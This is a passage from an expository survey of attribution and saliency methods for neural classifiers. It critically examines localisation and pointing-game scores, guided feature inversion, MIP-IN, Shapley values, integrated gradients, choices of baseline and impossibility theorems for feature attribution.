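The main numerical test compares a rectangle derived from each map with one drawn by people. The program sets a threshold at some multiple of the map's average value and takes the tightest rectangle around everything above it. It then calculates the "intersection over union", which is the area where the two rectangles overlap divided by the total area they cover. A ratio above 0.5 counts as a success, and the localisation error is the share of photographs that don't succeed.

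If the map's rectangle lies entirely inside the human one, the ratio is the fraction of the human rectangle that it covers. A 70-by-70 rectangle inside a 100-by-100 one has a ratio of 0.49 and fails, and a map of only the elephant's ear would fail for the same reason.

Du and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, excluding 1,762 with poor annotations, and chose the threshold with 1,000 annotated training photographs. Their error was 38.2%. For comparison, they quote earlier results, mostly from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017). Fong and Vedaldi's method optimises a mask for each photograph so that blurring a small region lowers the class score. The best quoted result is from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017). Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000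 photographs to draw such masks in a single pass, at more than a hundred images a second.

Dabkowski and Gal also tested two rectangles that don't depend on what the photograph shows. The table adds these and excitation backprop, which passes a signal from the class score back to the image through positive weights only.

| Method | Classifier | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle around the whole image | none | 59.7% |
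| Centred rectangle covering half the image | none | 46.3% |
| Earlier mask method | GoogLeNet | 43.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | GoogLeNet | 42.0% |
| Gradient | GoogLeNet | 41.7% |
| Excitation backprop | GoogLeNet | 39.0% |
| Guided feature inversion | VGG-19 | 38.2% |
| Real-time saliency | GoogLeNet | 36.9% |

Guided feature inversion clearly beats the centred rectangle, by 8 points. Its lead over the other methods is harder to judge because they explained a different classifier. The error of Dabkowski and Gal's method ranged from 36.7% to 39.8% depending on the classifier. The rule for drawing rectangles matters even more. Fong and Vedaldi tried three rules on excitation backprop and got errors of 46.1%, 39.0% and 38.7%. Du and colleagues left excitation backprop out of their comparison, and a difference of less than one point between it and guided feature inversion means little.

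The layer that supplies the channels has a much larger effect. The error is 38.2% with conv5_4, 43.7% with pool5, 49.2% with conv5_3 and 54.0% with pool4. The last two are worse than the centred rectangle, even though both layers have as many channels as conv5_4 and the same 14-by-14 grid. Du and colleagues explain that deeper layers distinguish classes better and that the pooling at pool5 loses position. The 11-point gap between the adjacent layers conv5_3 and conv5_4 suggests that the method succeeds where the channels already outline objects well. The paper doesn't give the error of the starting mask, the plain sum of conv5_4's channels, which would be useful to know.

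A second test, the pointing game, uses only the highest point of the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to test whether a map can pick out one object in a crowded scene. The program receives a category, such as "dog", and scores a hit if the highest point falls on any dog in the picture. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the categories.

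On the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC07, which has 20 categories, Du and colleagues report a pointing accuracy of 54.7% for their method. The gradient scored 53.1%, Grad-CAM 55.0%, and always pointing at the centre of the image 48.3%. Grad-CAM also builds its map as a weighted sum of a late layer's channels, but it takes the weights from the gradient of the class score, without any optimisation. The 80 optimisation steps therefore brought no improvement over Grad-CAM in pointing at objects. They may help with drawing rectangles around objects, since Fong and Vedaldi measured a localisation error of at least 47.5% for Grad-CAM, though on a different classifier.

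Zhang and colleagues report 69.5% accuracy for pointing at the centre of the same test photographs, 21 percentage points more than Du and colleagues. Pointing at the centre doesn't involve a classifier, so the two papers must have counted hits differently. Zhang and colleagues also accept points up to 15 pixels outside the object's rectangle, and Du and colleagues mention no such margin. Accuracies from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

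Pointing accuracy and localisation error can rank methods in opposite order. Zhang and colleagues tested a contrastive version of excitation backprop, which, for example, subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On GoogLeNet it had the best pointing accuracy of all the methods they tested, 85.1% against 79.3% for the plain version, but its localisation error was higher, 57.0% against 38.7%. The contrastive maps usually mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which suits pointing but not drawing a rectangle around the whole object.

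### Objects and evidence

Both measures compare a map with annotations made by people, and neither tests whether the network used the highlighted region. Guided backpropagation has a localisation error of 42.0%, slightly better than the 43.2% of Fong and Vedaldi's masks, which the program chooses for their effect on the class score. Yet Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps largely redraw the image and hardly change when a different class is chosen.

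Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to do well at finding objects, because the smallest part that matters may be a fragment of the object or something else. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, so a rectangle drawn around the masked area would count as an error. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar did. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars, so the network had probably learned to associate spoons with the label.

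Zhang and colleagues list similar cases as typical failures. Their map for a sink pointed to the tap, and their map for skis pointed to the ski poles. They suggest that the network's attention was on the wrong object because these objects often appear together. If so, the map correctly showed what the network relied on but was scored as a miss in the pointing game. Du and colleagues' map for "ski", which includes a helmet, could score lower for the same reason.

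Du and colleagues' method also drew a map for "zebra" in the photograph with the elephant, although the network gave that class a probability of only 0.2%. The map marks the zebra's body, and they present this as a success. The class terms reward a mask that raises the zebra score, and blurring the elephant would presumably do that, since softmax makes the classes compete. The map may therefore show which part of the photograph the network would classify as a zebra if the elephant weren't there, but it doesn't explain why the probability was 0.2%.

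The method would also draw a map for an animal that is not in the picture. The program stretches every mask to the full range from 0 to 1, so some region always gets the maximum value. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network at first had a similar fault, as it ignored the requested class and always marked the dominant object. They then gave it a wrong class in 30% of training cases and trained it to return an empty mask for those. In one of their examples, the trained network marks nothing when given the class "Irish setter" and a photograph without one.

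Du and colleagues also report a test with an altered photograph. The network classified the original as "trailer truck" with 95.8% confidence and, after an imperceptible change, as "container ship" with 48.0%. The method still located the truck when applied to the "trailer truck" class, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the prediction that needs explaining is now "container ship", and they show no map for it, so it is unclear whether the explanation changes with the prediction, as it should.

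A direct test of faithfulness would blur the highlighted region in one copy of the image and a random region of the same size in another, then compare the drops in the class score. The second stage computes the score of the remainder at every step, so half of the numbers needed already exist, but the paper doesn't report them. A fair test would need a baseline other than the one used in the optimisation. Du and colleagues don't replace the network's weights with random ones to see whether the maps change. This would be informative because the mask consists of convolutional channels and might still outline animals even if the fully connected layers, which assign the classes, were random. They also don't try the method on a classifier trained to rely on a known cue, which would let them check the map against the right answer.

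The map is also coarse. It has at most 196 independent positions, arranged in a 14-by-14 grid with a step of 16 pixels in the photograph. Interpolation makes the map look smooth without adding detail. A ski pole a few pixels wide becomes a broad smear. Du and colleagues had complained that reconstructions were too rough for delicate interpretation, but the map that replaces them also loses fine detail.

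### Keeping the loud parts of a song

*What are You Listening to?* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2018) used inversion to explain a network that classifies whether 1.6-second excerpts of music contain singing. The network receives each excerpt as a spectrogram, a grid that shows how loud each of 80 frequency bands is at 115 moments.

Following Dosovitskiy and Brox, Mishra and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild the spectrogram from the 64 features of the network's last hidden layer, using about 100,000 excerpts from 61 pop songs. To explain a prediction, they run the decoder, rescale its output to between 0 and 1, and set the original spectrogram to zero wherever the rescaled output is below 0.6. Unlike the difference map, this method treats a high value in the reconstruction itself as a sign of importance.

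The paper says this assumption seems reasonable but offers no argument for it. The decoder minimises squared error, so its output is an average over all excerpts with similar features. If bass notes are loud in most pop songs, the average will have loud bass whether or not the network uses it. The decoder can learn this from the songs alone, just as an image decoder learns that grass is green. The calculation also does not use the class.

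Some examples are encouraging. One excerpt has about 0.9 seconds of singing, then only instruments, and the network classified it as singing with 80% confidence. The map keeps mainly the frequencies from 300 to 1,500 hertz in the first second. For another excerpt, which the network classified as instrumental with 95% confidence, the map keeps the frequencies up to about 900 hertz.

Mishra and colleagues evaluated the method by feeding the masked spectrograms back into the network and counting how often its prediction changed. Du and colleagues' localisation and pointing scores do not test the network's response in this way. In about 3,000 excerpts from songs not used in training, keeping about 45% of the spectrogram changed the prediction in about 20% of cases. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the method found the most influential region in about 82% of the excerpts from two collections.

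An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than this conclusion implies. Masking the whole spectrogram changed only 60% of the answers. An empty input looks the same for every song, so the network presumably gives it a single default answer, which the other 40% of excerpts had from the start. For those excerpts, an unchanged answer under a partial mask might only mean that the mask removed enough to trigger the default. In the worst case, all the answers that changed under the partial mask were among the remaining 60%, and the method failed for a third of that group.

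The result also lacks a comparison with other regions of the same size. The loudest 45% of each spectrogram, or a random 45%, might preserve the answer just as often. Even if the selected region did better, the test would show only that the region is enough to preserve the answer. Calling it the most influential region would also require removing it and checking whether the answer changes.

Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 after looking at how it affected the results. Higher thresholds keep less of the spectrogram and change more of the classifier's answers. In a second collection of songs, the results were similar up to 0.6, but above it the share of changed answers was about 10 percentage points higher than in the first. They attribute this to the decoder, which was trained only on the first collection. The map can therefore be less reliable for music unlike the decoder's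 training data, even if the classifier is unchanged.

### Learning an inverse for each class

Mengnan Du and Xia Hu, who helped develop guided feature inversion, returned to the idea three years later in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021). The team acknowledges that many popular attribution maps don't reflect the network's decisions, and cites Nie and colleagues among the evidence. Its alternative, MIP-IN, starts with the raw score of one class and works back towards the image through inverses that it learns separately for each layer.

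The first inverse uses the class score to predict the features of the layer below. The next uses the output of the first to predict the features one layer further down, and so on. Each inverse is linear and minimises squared error over many images. For max-pooling, the program records which position held the largest value and puts the signal back there. To fit the result to one photograph, it sets the signal to zero wherever the network's own feature was zero. Multiplying the weights of all the inverses together produces the map.

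Deng and colleagues justify this with information theory. They want the reconstructed signal to preserve as much as possible of what the input and the class score have in common, and use squared error as a practical approximation. But the first step can be written out, and it is an ordinary regression. Ignoring a small penalty on large weights, the inverse multiplies the class score $S_c$ by

$$w_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(f_i, S_c)}{\operatorname{var}(S_c)}$$

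to predict the feature $f_i$. The weight $w_i$ is large if the feature tends to rise with the class score, whether or not the network uses the feature to compute that score.

Suppose $f_1$ responds to elephants and $f_2$ to dry grass, the two always have the same value in the training images, and the class score is $f_1$. Both features then get a weight of 1. The map would highlight the grass as strongly as the elephant, although the grass has no effect on the score. Features that can be predicted from the score don't necessarily affect it, and neither do details that can be reconstructed.

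Deng and colleagues first checked whether the reconstructed signal preserves the class score. They fed it back into three small networks, and the raw score changed on average by 10.1% and 16.5% in the two networks for handwritten digits and by 21.1% in the one for small colour photographs. This supports the claim that the signal contains enough information for the prediction, but it doesn't show that each highlighted part contributed.

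For ImageNet, they learn inverses only from the class scores down to the last convolutional layer. In VGG-19 that layer is a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels. They average over the channels and enlarge the result, so the maps are coarser than those of 2018. They also measure localisation differently. If the human rectangle contains $n$ pixels, they take the $n$ highest-scoring pixels and calculate the share that falls inside it. They use photographs where the rectangle covers less than a third of the image, so a random map would score below 0.33.

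MIP-IN reached 0.648 on VGG-19 and 0.662 on ResNet50. The next best method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, reached 0.518 and 0.541, and Grad-CAM reached 0.486 and 0.512. The improvement is large, but Deng and colleagues describe it as consistency with human cognition, which concerns the maps' plausibility. As with the 2018 scores, a map that correctly marked a spoon as evidence for chocolate sauce would score badly.

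They also tested whether the maps depend on the class, which the 2018 paper only illustrated with examples. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, MIP-IN marks the dog for "bull mastiff" and the cat for "tiger cat", while guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for both. Over 1,000 photographs, MIP-IN's maps for two arbitrary classes differed much more than guided backpropagation's did. MIP-IN's maps therefore depend on the class, but it learns a separate inverse for each class, so the maps would differ even if they mainly showed what tends to accompany each class in the training images.

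Deng and colleagues name insensitivity to the network's weights as a second sign of an unfaithful method, but they report no test of MIP-IN with random weights. They propose checking instead whether a method gives readable maps for a network without convolution or max-pooling, since those operations helped earlier methods redraw the image. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, MIP-IN's maps show the digits much more cleanly than the other methods' maps. A clean digit is weak evidence of faithfulness, though, because regressing pixels on the score for "0" would also tend to produce the shape of a typical 0, however the network recognises it.

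Fong and colleagues first mask channels and measure the effect on a class score, to look for the channels that the score depends on. They then use feature inversion only to show people what the selected channels respond to.

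## What makes part of an input responsible for a prediction?

Du and colleagues wanted their mask to keep a part of the image that is both sufficient and necessary for the class. These aims can conflict. If a network can recognise an elephant from either the trunk or an ear, the trunk is sufficient because it preserves the score on its own, but it is not necessary because blurring it leaves the ear visible and the score unchanged. Whether the trunk is "responsible" for the prediction depends on which of several definitions researchers use.

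### Keeping a part and removing a part

Let $x_1$ be 1 if a picture shows a trunk and 0 if it doesn't, and define $x_2$ the same way for an ear. Suppose one classifier gives "elephant" a score of 1 if the picture shows a trunk or an ear, and another gives it a score of 1 only if the picture shows both. Otherwise the score is 0. The photograph being explained shows both parts, and removing a part sets its variable to the baseline value, 0.

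| Parts kept | Score with "or" | Score with "and" |
|---|---|---|
| trunk and ear | 1 | 1 |
| trunk only | 1 | 0 |
| ear only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Write $h(x)$ for the predicted class, $x_A$ for the pixels in part $A$, $x_{\text{rest}}$ for the other pixels and $b$ for the baseline. The definitions of a sufficient and a necessary part are then

$$A \text{ is sufficient if } h(x_A, b_{\text{rest}}) = h(x), \qquad A \text{ is necessary if } h(b_A, x_{\text{rest}}) \neq h(x)$$

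Each part is sufficient but not necessary if the network's rule is "trunk or ear", and necessary but not sufficient if the rule is "trunk and ear". The right definition of responsibility depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what led to the prediction may be content with a sufficient part, while someone who wants to change the prediction needs a necessary one.

Both definitions give a yes or no, but *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) turns them into degrees. To measure an input's necessity, a program changes only that input and counts how often doing so can change the prediction. To measure its sufficiency, the program holds that input fixed and varies all the others. If the program keeps the trunk in every trial and removes the ear in half of them, the "or" classifier still predicts "elephant" every time, while the "and" classifier does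 so only half the time.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes the two kinds of explanation as complementary and often incomplete. It combines them with an adjustable trade-off, and its experiments find important sets of inputs that either criterion alone would miss. It also reports that many common attribution methods do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient inputs.

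### Local sensitivity

The gradient, which covers only small changes to an input, is

$$G_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

To calculate the gradient for the two classifiers, we have to define their scores for inputs between 0 and 1, such as a half-faded trunk. A simple choice is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ for "or" and $x_1x_2$ for "and", which give the right scores in all four rows of the table. Both inputs are 1 in the photograph, so the gradient with respect to the trunk, $x_1$, is $1 - x_2 = 0$ for "or" and $x_2 = 1$ for "and".

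The gradient therefore differs between the classifiers, but for "or" it is 0 for both parts, even though removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. A map of the gradient would be blank over the only evidence the classifier has. This happens because the score is already at its maximum, so a small change in one part doesn't affect it while the other is present.

### Dividing up the score

Other methods start from the difference between the score of the photograph and the score of the baseline, and divide it among the inputs. The best known way of doing so comes from game theory, where Shapley asked in 1953 how to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Let $v(A)$ be the class score when the network receives the inputs in $A$ and baselines for the rest. With $n$ inputs in total, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

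$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \not\ni i} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big]$$

The bracket is what input $i$ adds to the score when the inputs in $A$ are already present. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the fraction is the probability that exactly those inputs come before $i$ in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount an input adds when the inputs arrive in random order.

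Two inputs can be added in only two orders. In the "or" classifier, the trunk contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added after the ear, for an average of ½. In the "and" classifier, it contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so the average is again ½. The ear also averages ½ in both classifiers.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, divides up the score by gradually fading from the baseline $b$ to the photograph $x$ in a straight line. It adds up the gradients along the way:

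$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

At step $t$, both parts have the value $t$. The gradient for the trunk is then $1-t$ with "or" and $t$ with "and". It falls from 1 to 0 with "or" and rises from 0 to 1 with "and", so the integral is ½ in both cases. Adding up gradients along the path gives the "or" classifier a sensible map, but it removes the difference between the two classifiers that the gradient at the photograph showed.

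| What the trunk gets | With "or" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Score gained by adding only the trunk to the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Score lost by removing only the trunk from the photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |

With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the first two rows. The average of 1 and 0 is the same as that of 0 and 1, so a map that shows the trunk and ear at equal strength doesn't reveal whether covering the trunk would change the answer. A separate map for each of these rows would reveal it.

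Shapley values lose more information when there are more inputs. Each of ten parts of the elephant would get a Shapley value of 0.1 if any one of them were enough for the prediction, and also if the classifier needed all ten. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) constructs an infinite family of three-player games in which every player has a Shapley value of zero. The three pairs of players can have any scores, so the Shapley values give no information about them.

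The problem disappears if the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, because each input then adds the same amount whatever else is present. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves a version of this for explanations in terms of concepts. If the last part of the model is such a sum, inserting a concept, removing it, and multiplying the gradient by the input all give the same contributions. Otherwise, they can give different ones.

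With only two inputs, one can also test directly whether a prediction needs both or only one. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) runs a model that handles images and text once with both inputs and once with each alone, then checks which inputs reproduce the joint answer by themselves. If both do, the label is "either", and if neither does, it is "both". This rule would label the two elephant classifiers correctly. Extending it to an image with thousands of regions means testing combinations of regions, and the number of combinations doubles with each region added.

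### What replaces a missing part

All the definitions except the gradient compare the photograph with another image. Every pixel must have some value, so a network has no input that means "missing", and the program has to replace whatever it removes with a baseline.

A score that is a weighted sum shows the effect most simply. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the Shapley value of an input in such a model as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 2 and a brightness of 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Replacing the average with a fixed baseline gives

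$$2(0.5 - 0) = 1, \qquad 2(0.5-0.5) = 0, \qquad 2(0.5-1) = -1$$

for black, mid-grey and white. The pixel counts as evidence for the class, as irrelevant, or as evidence against it, although the network and the photograph are the same. The gradient is 2 in every case.

A range of typical values can have the same effect as a fixed baseline. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the score $x_1 - x_2^2$ for someone with $x_2 = 4$. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the population average of $x_2^2$ minus 16. If the population's values are spread evenly from 2 to 5, the average square is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 8, the average square is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. This person might take the positive value as a reason to increase $x_2$, but the gradient is −8 in both populations, so a small increase would lower the score.

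For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. A black pixel in the photograph then gets an attribution of zero because $x_i - b_i$ is zero. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this baseline for photographs of skin because a dark lesion is an important sign of melanoma. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the darkest part of the lesion no importance, even if the network relied on it completely.

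Other baselines avoid this problem but test different things. Covering the trunk with a grey patch tests whether the prediction depends on what distinguishes the trunk from plain grey. But the patch also adds a visible outline, which could itself lower the score.

A blurred copy keeps the colours and the rough layout, so it mainly tests fine detail. Blurring the elephant's wrinkles tests whether the prediction depends on them. Blurring a clear sky changes almost nothing, so the sky gets a score near zero even if its blue matters. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) modifies integrated gradients to follow a path of increasing blur. It recommends ending with a blur strong enough to leave no information in the image, which removes the broad shapes as well as the fine detail.

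Noise removes the colours and shapes but adds its own texture. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that explanations relative to a black image or uniform noise are hard to interpret because the network saw nothing like either in training. Averaging the maps over many noise images gives a somewhat cleaner result, but those images are still unlike the training data.

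Filling the gap with plausible generated content tests whether the network would still predict "elephant" if something ordinary replaced the trunk. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a related method for medical images, MedXGAN, in which a generative network edits the entire image into a plausible one with a class score near zero. The resulting attribution is based on the difference between the patient's scan and a similar scan without the disease, which is probably closer to what a doctor wants to know than a comparison with a black rectangle.

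However, realistic infill can give credit to something that doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose the class score is 1 if the picture shows an elephant and 0 otherwise, whether or not there is dry grass. Half of the training photographs show an elephant on dry grass, and the other half show neither. Given no part of the picture, a generator fills in an elephant half the time, so the average score is 0.5. Given only the dry grass, it always fills in an elephant, so the score is 1. The grass therefore gets credit for raising the score by 0.5.

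The grass therefore adds 0.5 if it comes before the elephant and nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the same as the elephant's. If the program instead fills each gap independently of what it kept, the elephant gets 0.5 and the grass gets 0. Researchers call the first version observational and the second interventional. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains why the observational version doesn't violate Shapley's rule that a player without influence gets nothing. Although the grass doesn't influence the network's output, it influences the game that the infill creates.

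The independent version seems better here for faithfulness, as opposed to learning about the world, because it assigns no credit to an input that the network ignores. But it can produce a picture of a zebra with an elephant's ear, and the network's response to such a picture may have little bearing on its response to normal photographs.

The choice of baseline also has a large effect in real networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. It scored the maps with a test that adds and removes the highest-ranked pixels, where a higher score is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. But a variant that chooses its own path did best with the average colour, and the paper's own method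 did best with the all-zero image.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines with one method and found that their effects depended on the network. With EVA-02, a vision transformer, a baseline made by shuffling windows of the image ranked first on one measure of quality and last on two others. More tuning is unlikely to produce a baseline that is right for every purpose, because choosing a baseline is part of choosing which question to ask about the prediction.

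### An impossibility theorem

The "or" and "and" classifiers get the same Shapley values but react differently to the loss of the trunk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is very general. They consider any attribution method that is complete and linear, as Shapley values and integrated gradients both are.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline:

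$$\sum_i \phi_i = S_c(x) - S_c(b)$$

Linearity concerns models whose outputs are sums. If the score is a sum of separate functions, $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, the attribution of each input has to equal what the method would give it when run on that input's function alone. But when a function has just one input, completeness leaves no choice, because the input must get the whole difference. The two properties together therefore give

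$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$$

for every such model. The attribution depends on the function at only two points, the input's actual value and its baseline, and contains no information about what happens anywhere else.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 1 and the baseline is 0. In network A, the pixel's contribution to the score equals its brightness. In network B, the contribution rises steadily to 1.2 at a brightness of 0.8, then falls steadily to 1 at a brightness of 1. Both contributions start at 0 and end at 1, so the attribution is +1 in both networks. But dimming the pixel to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.1 in network A and raises it by 0.1 in network B.

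No rule for reading attributions can answer correctly for both networks, because both networks give it the same attributions. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help. A rule that predicts "dimming lowers the score" 80% of the time is right 80% of the time about network A and 20% of the time about network B. The two rates always add up to 100%, as they would for a rule that ignored the attributions and guessed.

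The argument works only if the model class contains both A and B. If every model were a weighted sum, the pixel's contribution would be a straight line, and a positive attribution would mean that dimming the pixel lowers the score. The class of neural networks includes both, since a few ReLU features can produce the bend in network B. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several practical tasks, such as checking whether a model relies on a spurious cue or advising someone how to get a different decision.

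The theorem proves that attributions can be no better than guessing in the worst case, not that they are this bad for VGG-19 and a photograph of an elephant. A particular network might behave much more like A than B, but its attributions aren't evidence of this, so anyone who relies on them needs evidence from elsewhere.

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is +1 in network A and −1 in network B, and correctly predicts the effect of slight dimming in both. It fails for larger changes. Dimming the pixel to 0.5 in network B lowers the score to 0.75, but linear extrapolation from the gradient predicts a rise to 1.5.

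Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, after which running the model many times can do better than a complicated attribution method. One can learn how dimming the pixel to 0.9 affects the score by dimming it and running the model again. A question about a range of changes takes more runs. If 1% of the permitted changes would alter the prediction, 300 random tries have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Questions about which part of an image is necessary or sufficient are also concrete once the baseline is fixed, but they are much harder to answer by trial because an image has so many possible parts.

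### The case for axioms

Defenders of axiomatic attribution can accept the theorem and still argue that completeness is worth having. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. For example, if the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the trunk's attribution is 0.4, the trunk accounts for half of the rise. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes completeness as a full accounting of the change in the score. It also defends linearity, arguing that when several models vote, the group's attribution should be the weighted sum of its members' attributions.

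Without completeness and linearity, a method's scores may be useful only for ranking, as in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). Its method learns scores for the internal parts of a language model by finding which parts to keep when it can keep only a fixed number. The method only compares scores with each other, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 0.4 has no meaning by itself. The paper proves that the method is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to it, but its rankings could still be wrong.

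Another argument for axioms is that they leave only one possible answer. Otherwise, a researcher could keep trying methods until one gave a pleasing map. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that Shapley values are the only explanation that satisfies four conditions, including a form of completeness, and concludes that the axiomatic motivation for using them is valid.

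However, the proof assumes that a way of replacing the missing inputs has already been chosen. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that different choices of the function $v$ give different Shapley values, all of which satisfy the axioms. In the dry grass example, the grass gets 0.25 under one choice and 0 under the other, and each is the unique Shapley value for that choice. The axioms therefore can't determine which baseline to use, and a researcher can still change the baseline until the map looks the way they want.

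Christoph Molnar makes a more practical defence in the essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He agrees with many individual criticisms, including that no one knows what a perfect attribution would look like, but he objects to the "explainability perfectionism" of giving up the methods because they are flawed. His argument is persuasive when people use a map to choose what to test next, since a bad choice only wastes a test, but much less so when the map is the only evidence that a network makes its decisions properly.

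### Changing the requirements

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They show that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and a rule that unused inputs receive zero attribution, its attributions must equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is small if the score is nearly linear in the inputs. They suggest that known faults of this gradient formula, such as its tendency to act as an edge detector, may therefore affect every method that satisfies the axioms.

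The remainder is not small for the elephant classifiers. The formula gives the trunk 0 with "or" and 1 with "and", while integrated gradients gives ½ in both cases. The resemblance to the simple formula is weakest when inputs interact strongly, so the warning about shared faults applies less there.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They define attributions for very simple functions, which are 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, and build up other models by adding such functions together. In their example with two inputs between 0 and 1, one natural choice gives

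$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy$$

which holds the first input fixed and averages the output over all values of the second. For the trunk, this works out to 1 with "or" and ½ with "and". Dropping completeness thus makes it possible to tell the classifiers apart, though the attributions for "or" now add up to 2 when the score is only 1. The formula measures something close to sufficiency, and other choices for the simple functions produce other existing methods. The question of what "responsible" means comes back as a choice of starting point.

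*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. Before receiving the explanation, the user knows a class of functions that contains the model and the model's prediction for one input. Complexity here means roughly how well functions from the set can fit random labels.

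By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because a slope at one point is compatible with any behaviour a short distance away. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the function's gradients are small and change slowly. Suppose the score is 0.9, the slope for one input is 2, and the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of that input. If the input increases by 0.1, the new score must lie between 1.095 and 1.105.

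Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. The analysis covers tabular data, not images, but they see a connection to earlier findings that robust image classifiers have more readable gradients than ordinary ones. They also suggest supplementing an explanation with a guarantee that it holds throughout a region around the input. They conjecture informally that a model with useful explanations of this kind for every input must already be simple. The results support this for the methods they study, though by their measure of usefulness, even an explanation that correctly answers one narrow question would count as uninformative.

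Correlated inputs cause another problem when an explanation is meant to hold for more than one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning it orders every pair) all at once. Training can produce several equally accurate models, some of which rely more on the trunk and others more on the ear, so no single ranking of the two is faithful to all of them. One fixed network can still have a faithful explanation, but that explanation may not hold after retraining.

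Even for a fixed model, a single attribution may not be enough. Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that, in general, no method can both indicate a change that achieves a desired outcome and vary smoothly with the input. Suppose a classifier labels an image "elephant" if one pixel's brightness is below 0.4 or above 0.6, and the brightness can change by at most 0.12. At a brightness of 0.45, only darkening the pixel produces that label, so its attribution must be negative, and at 0.55 only brightening does, so it must be positive. An attribution that varies smoothly must be zero somewhere in between, which indicates no change, even though at 0.5 either direction would work.

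Fokkema et al. discuss returning a set of attributions as one way around this. At a brightness of 0.5, the set would contain both directions. The same idea suits the "or" classifier, where the trunk alone was sufficient and so was the ear alone. A single map that gives each of them ½ doesn't show that either was sufficient by itself.

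## Why is the responsible part hard to find automatically?

After choosing a definition and a baseline, a researcher still has to find the part of the image that fits them. For example, the smallest sufficient part is the fewest regions of the elephant photograph that keep the prediction "African elephant" when the baseline replaces everything else. Testing one candidate takes a single run of the network, but there are far too many to test them all.

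### Counting the candidates

Suppose a program divides the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, like that of VGG-19's last pooling layer. It can keep or replace each of the 49 cells, which gives $2^{49}$, or about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, possible parts. Testing them all at a thousand runs per second would take about 18,000 years. A 14-by-14 grid has about $10^{59}$ possible parts.

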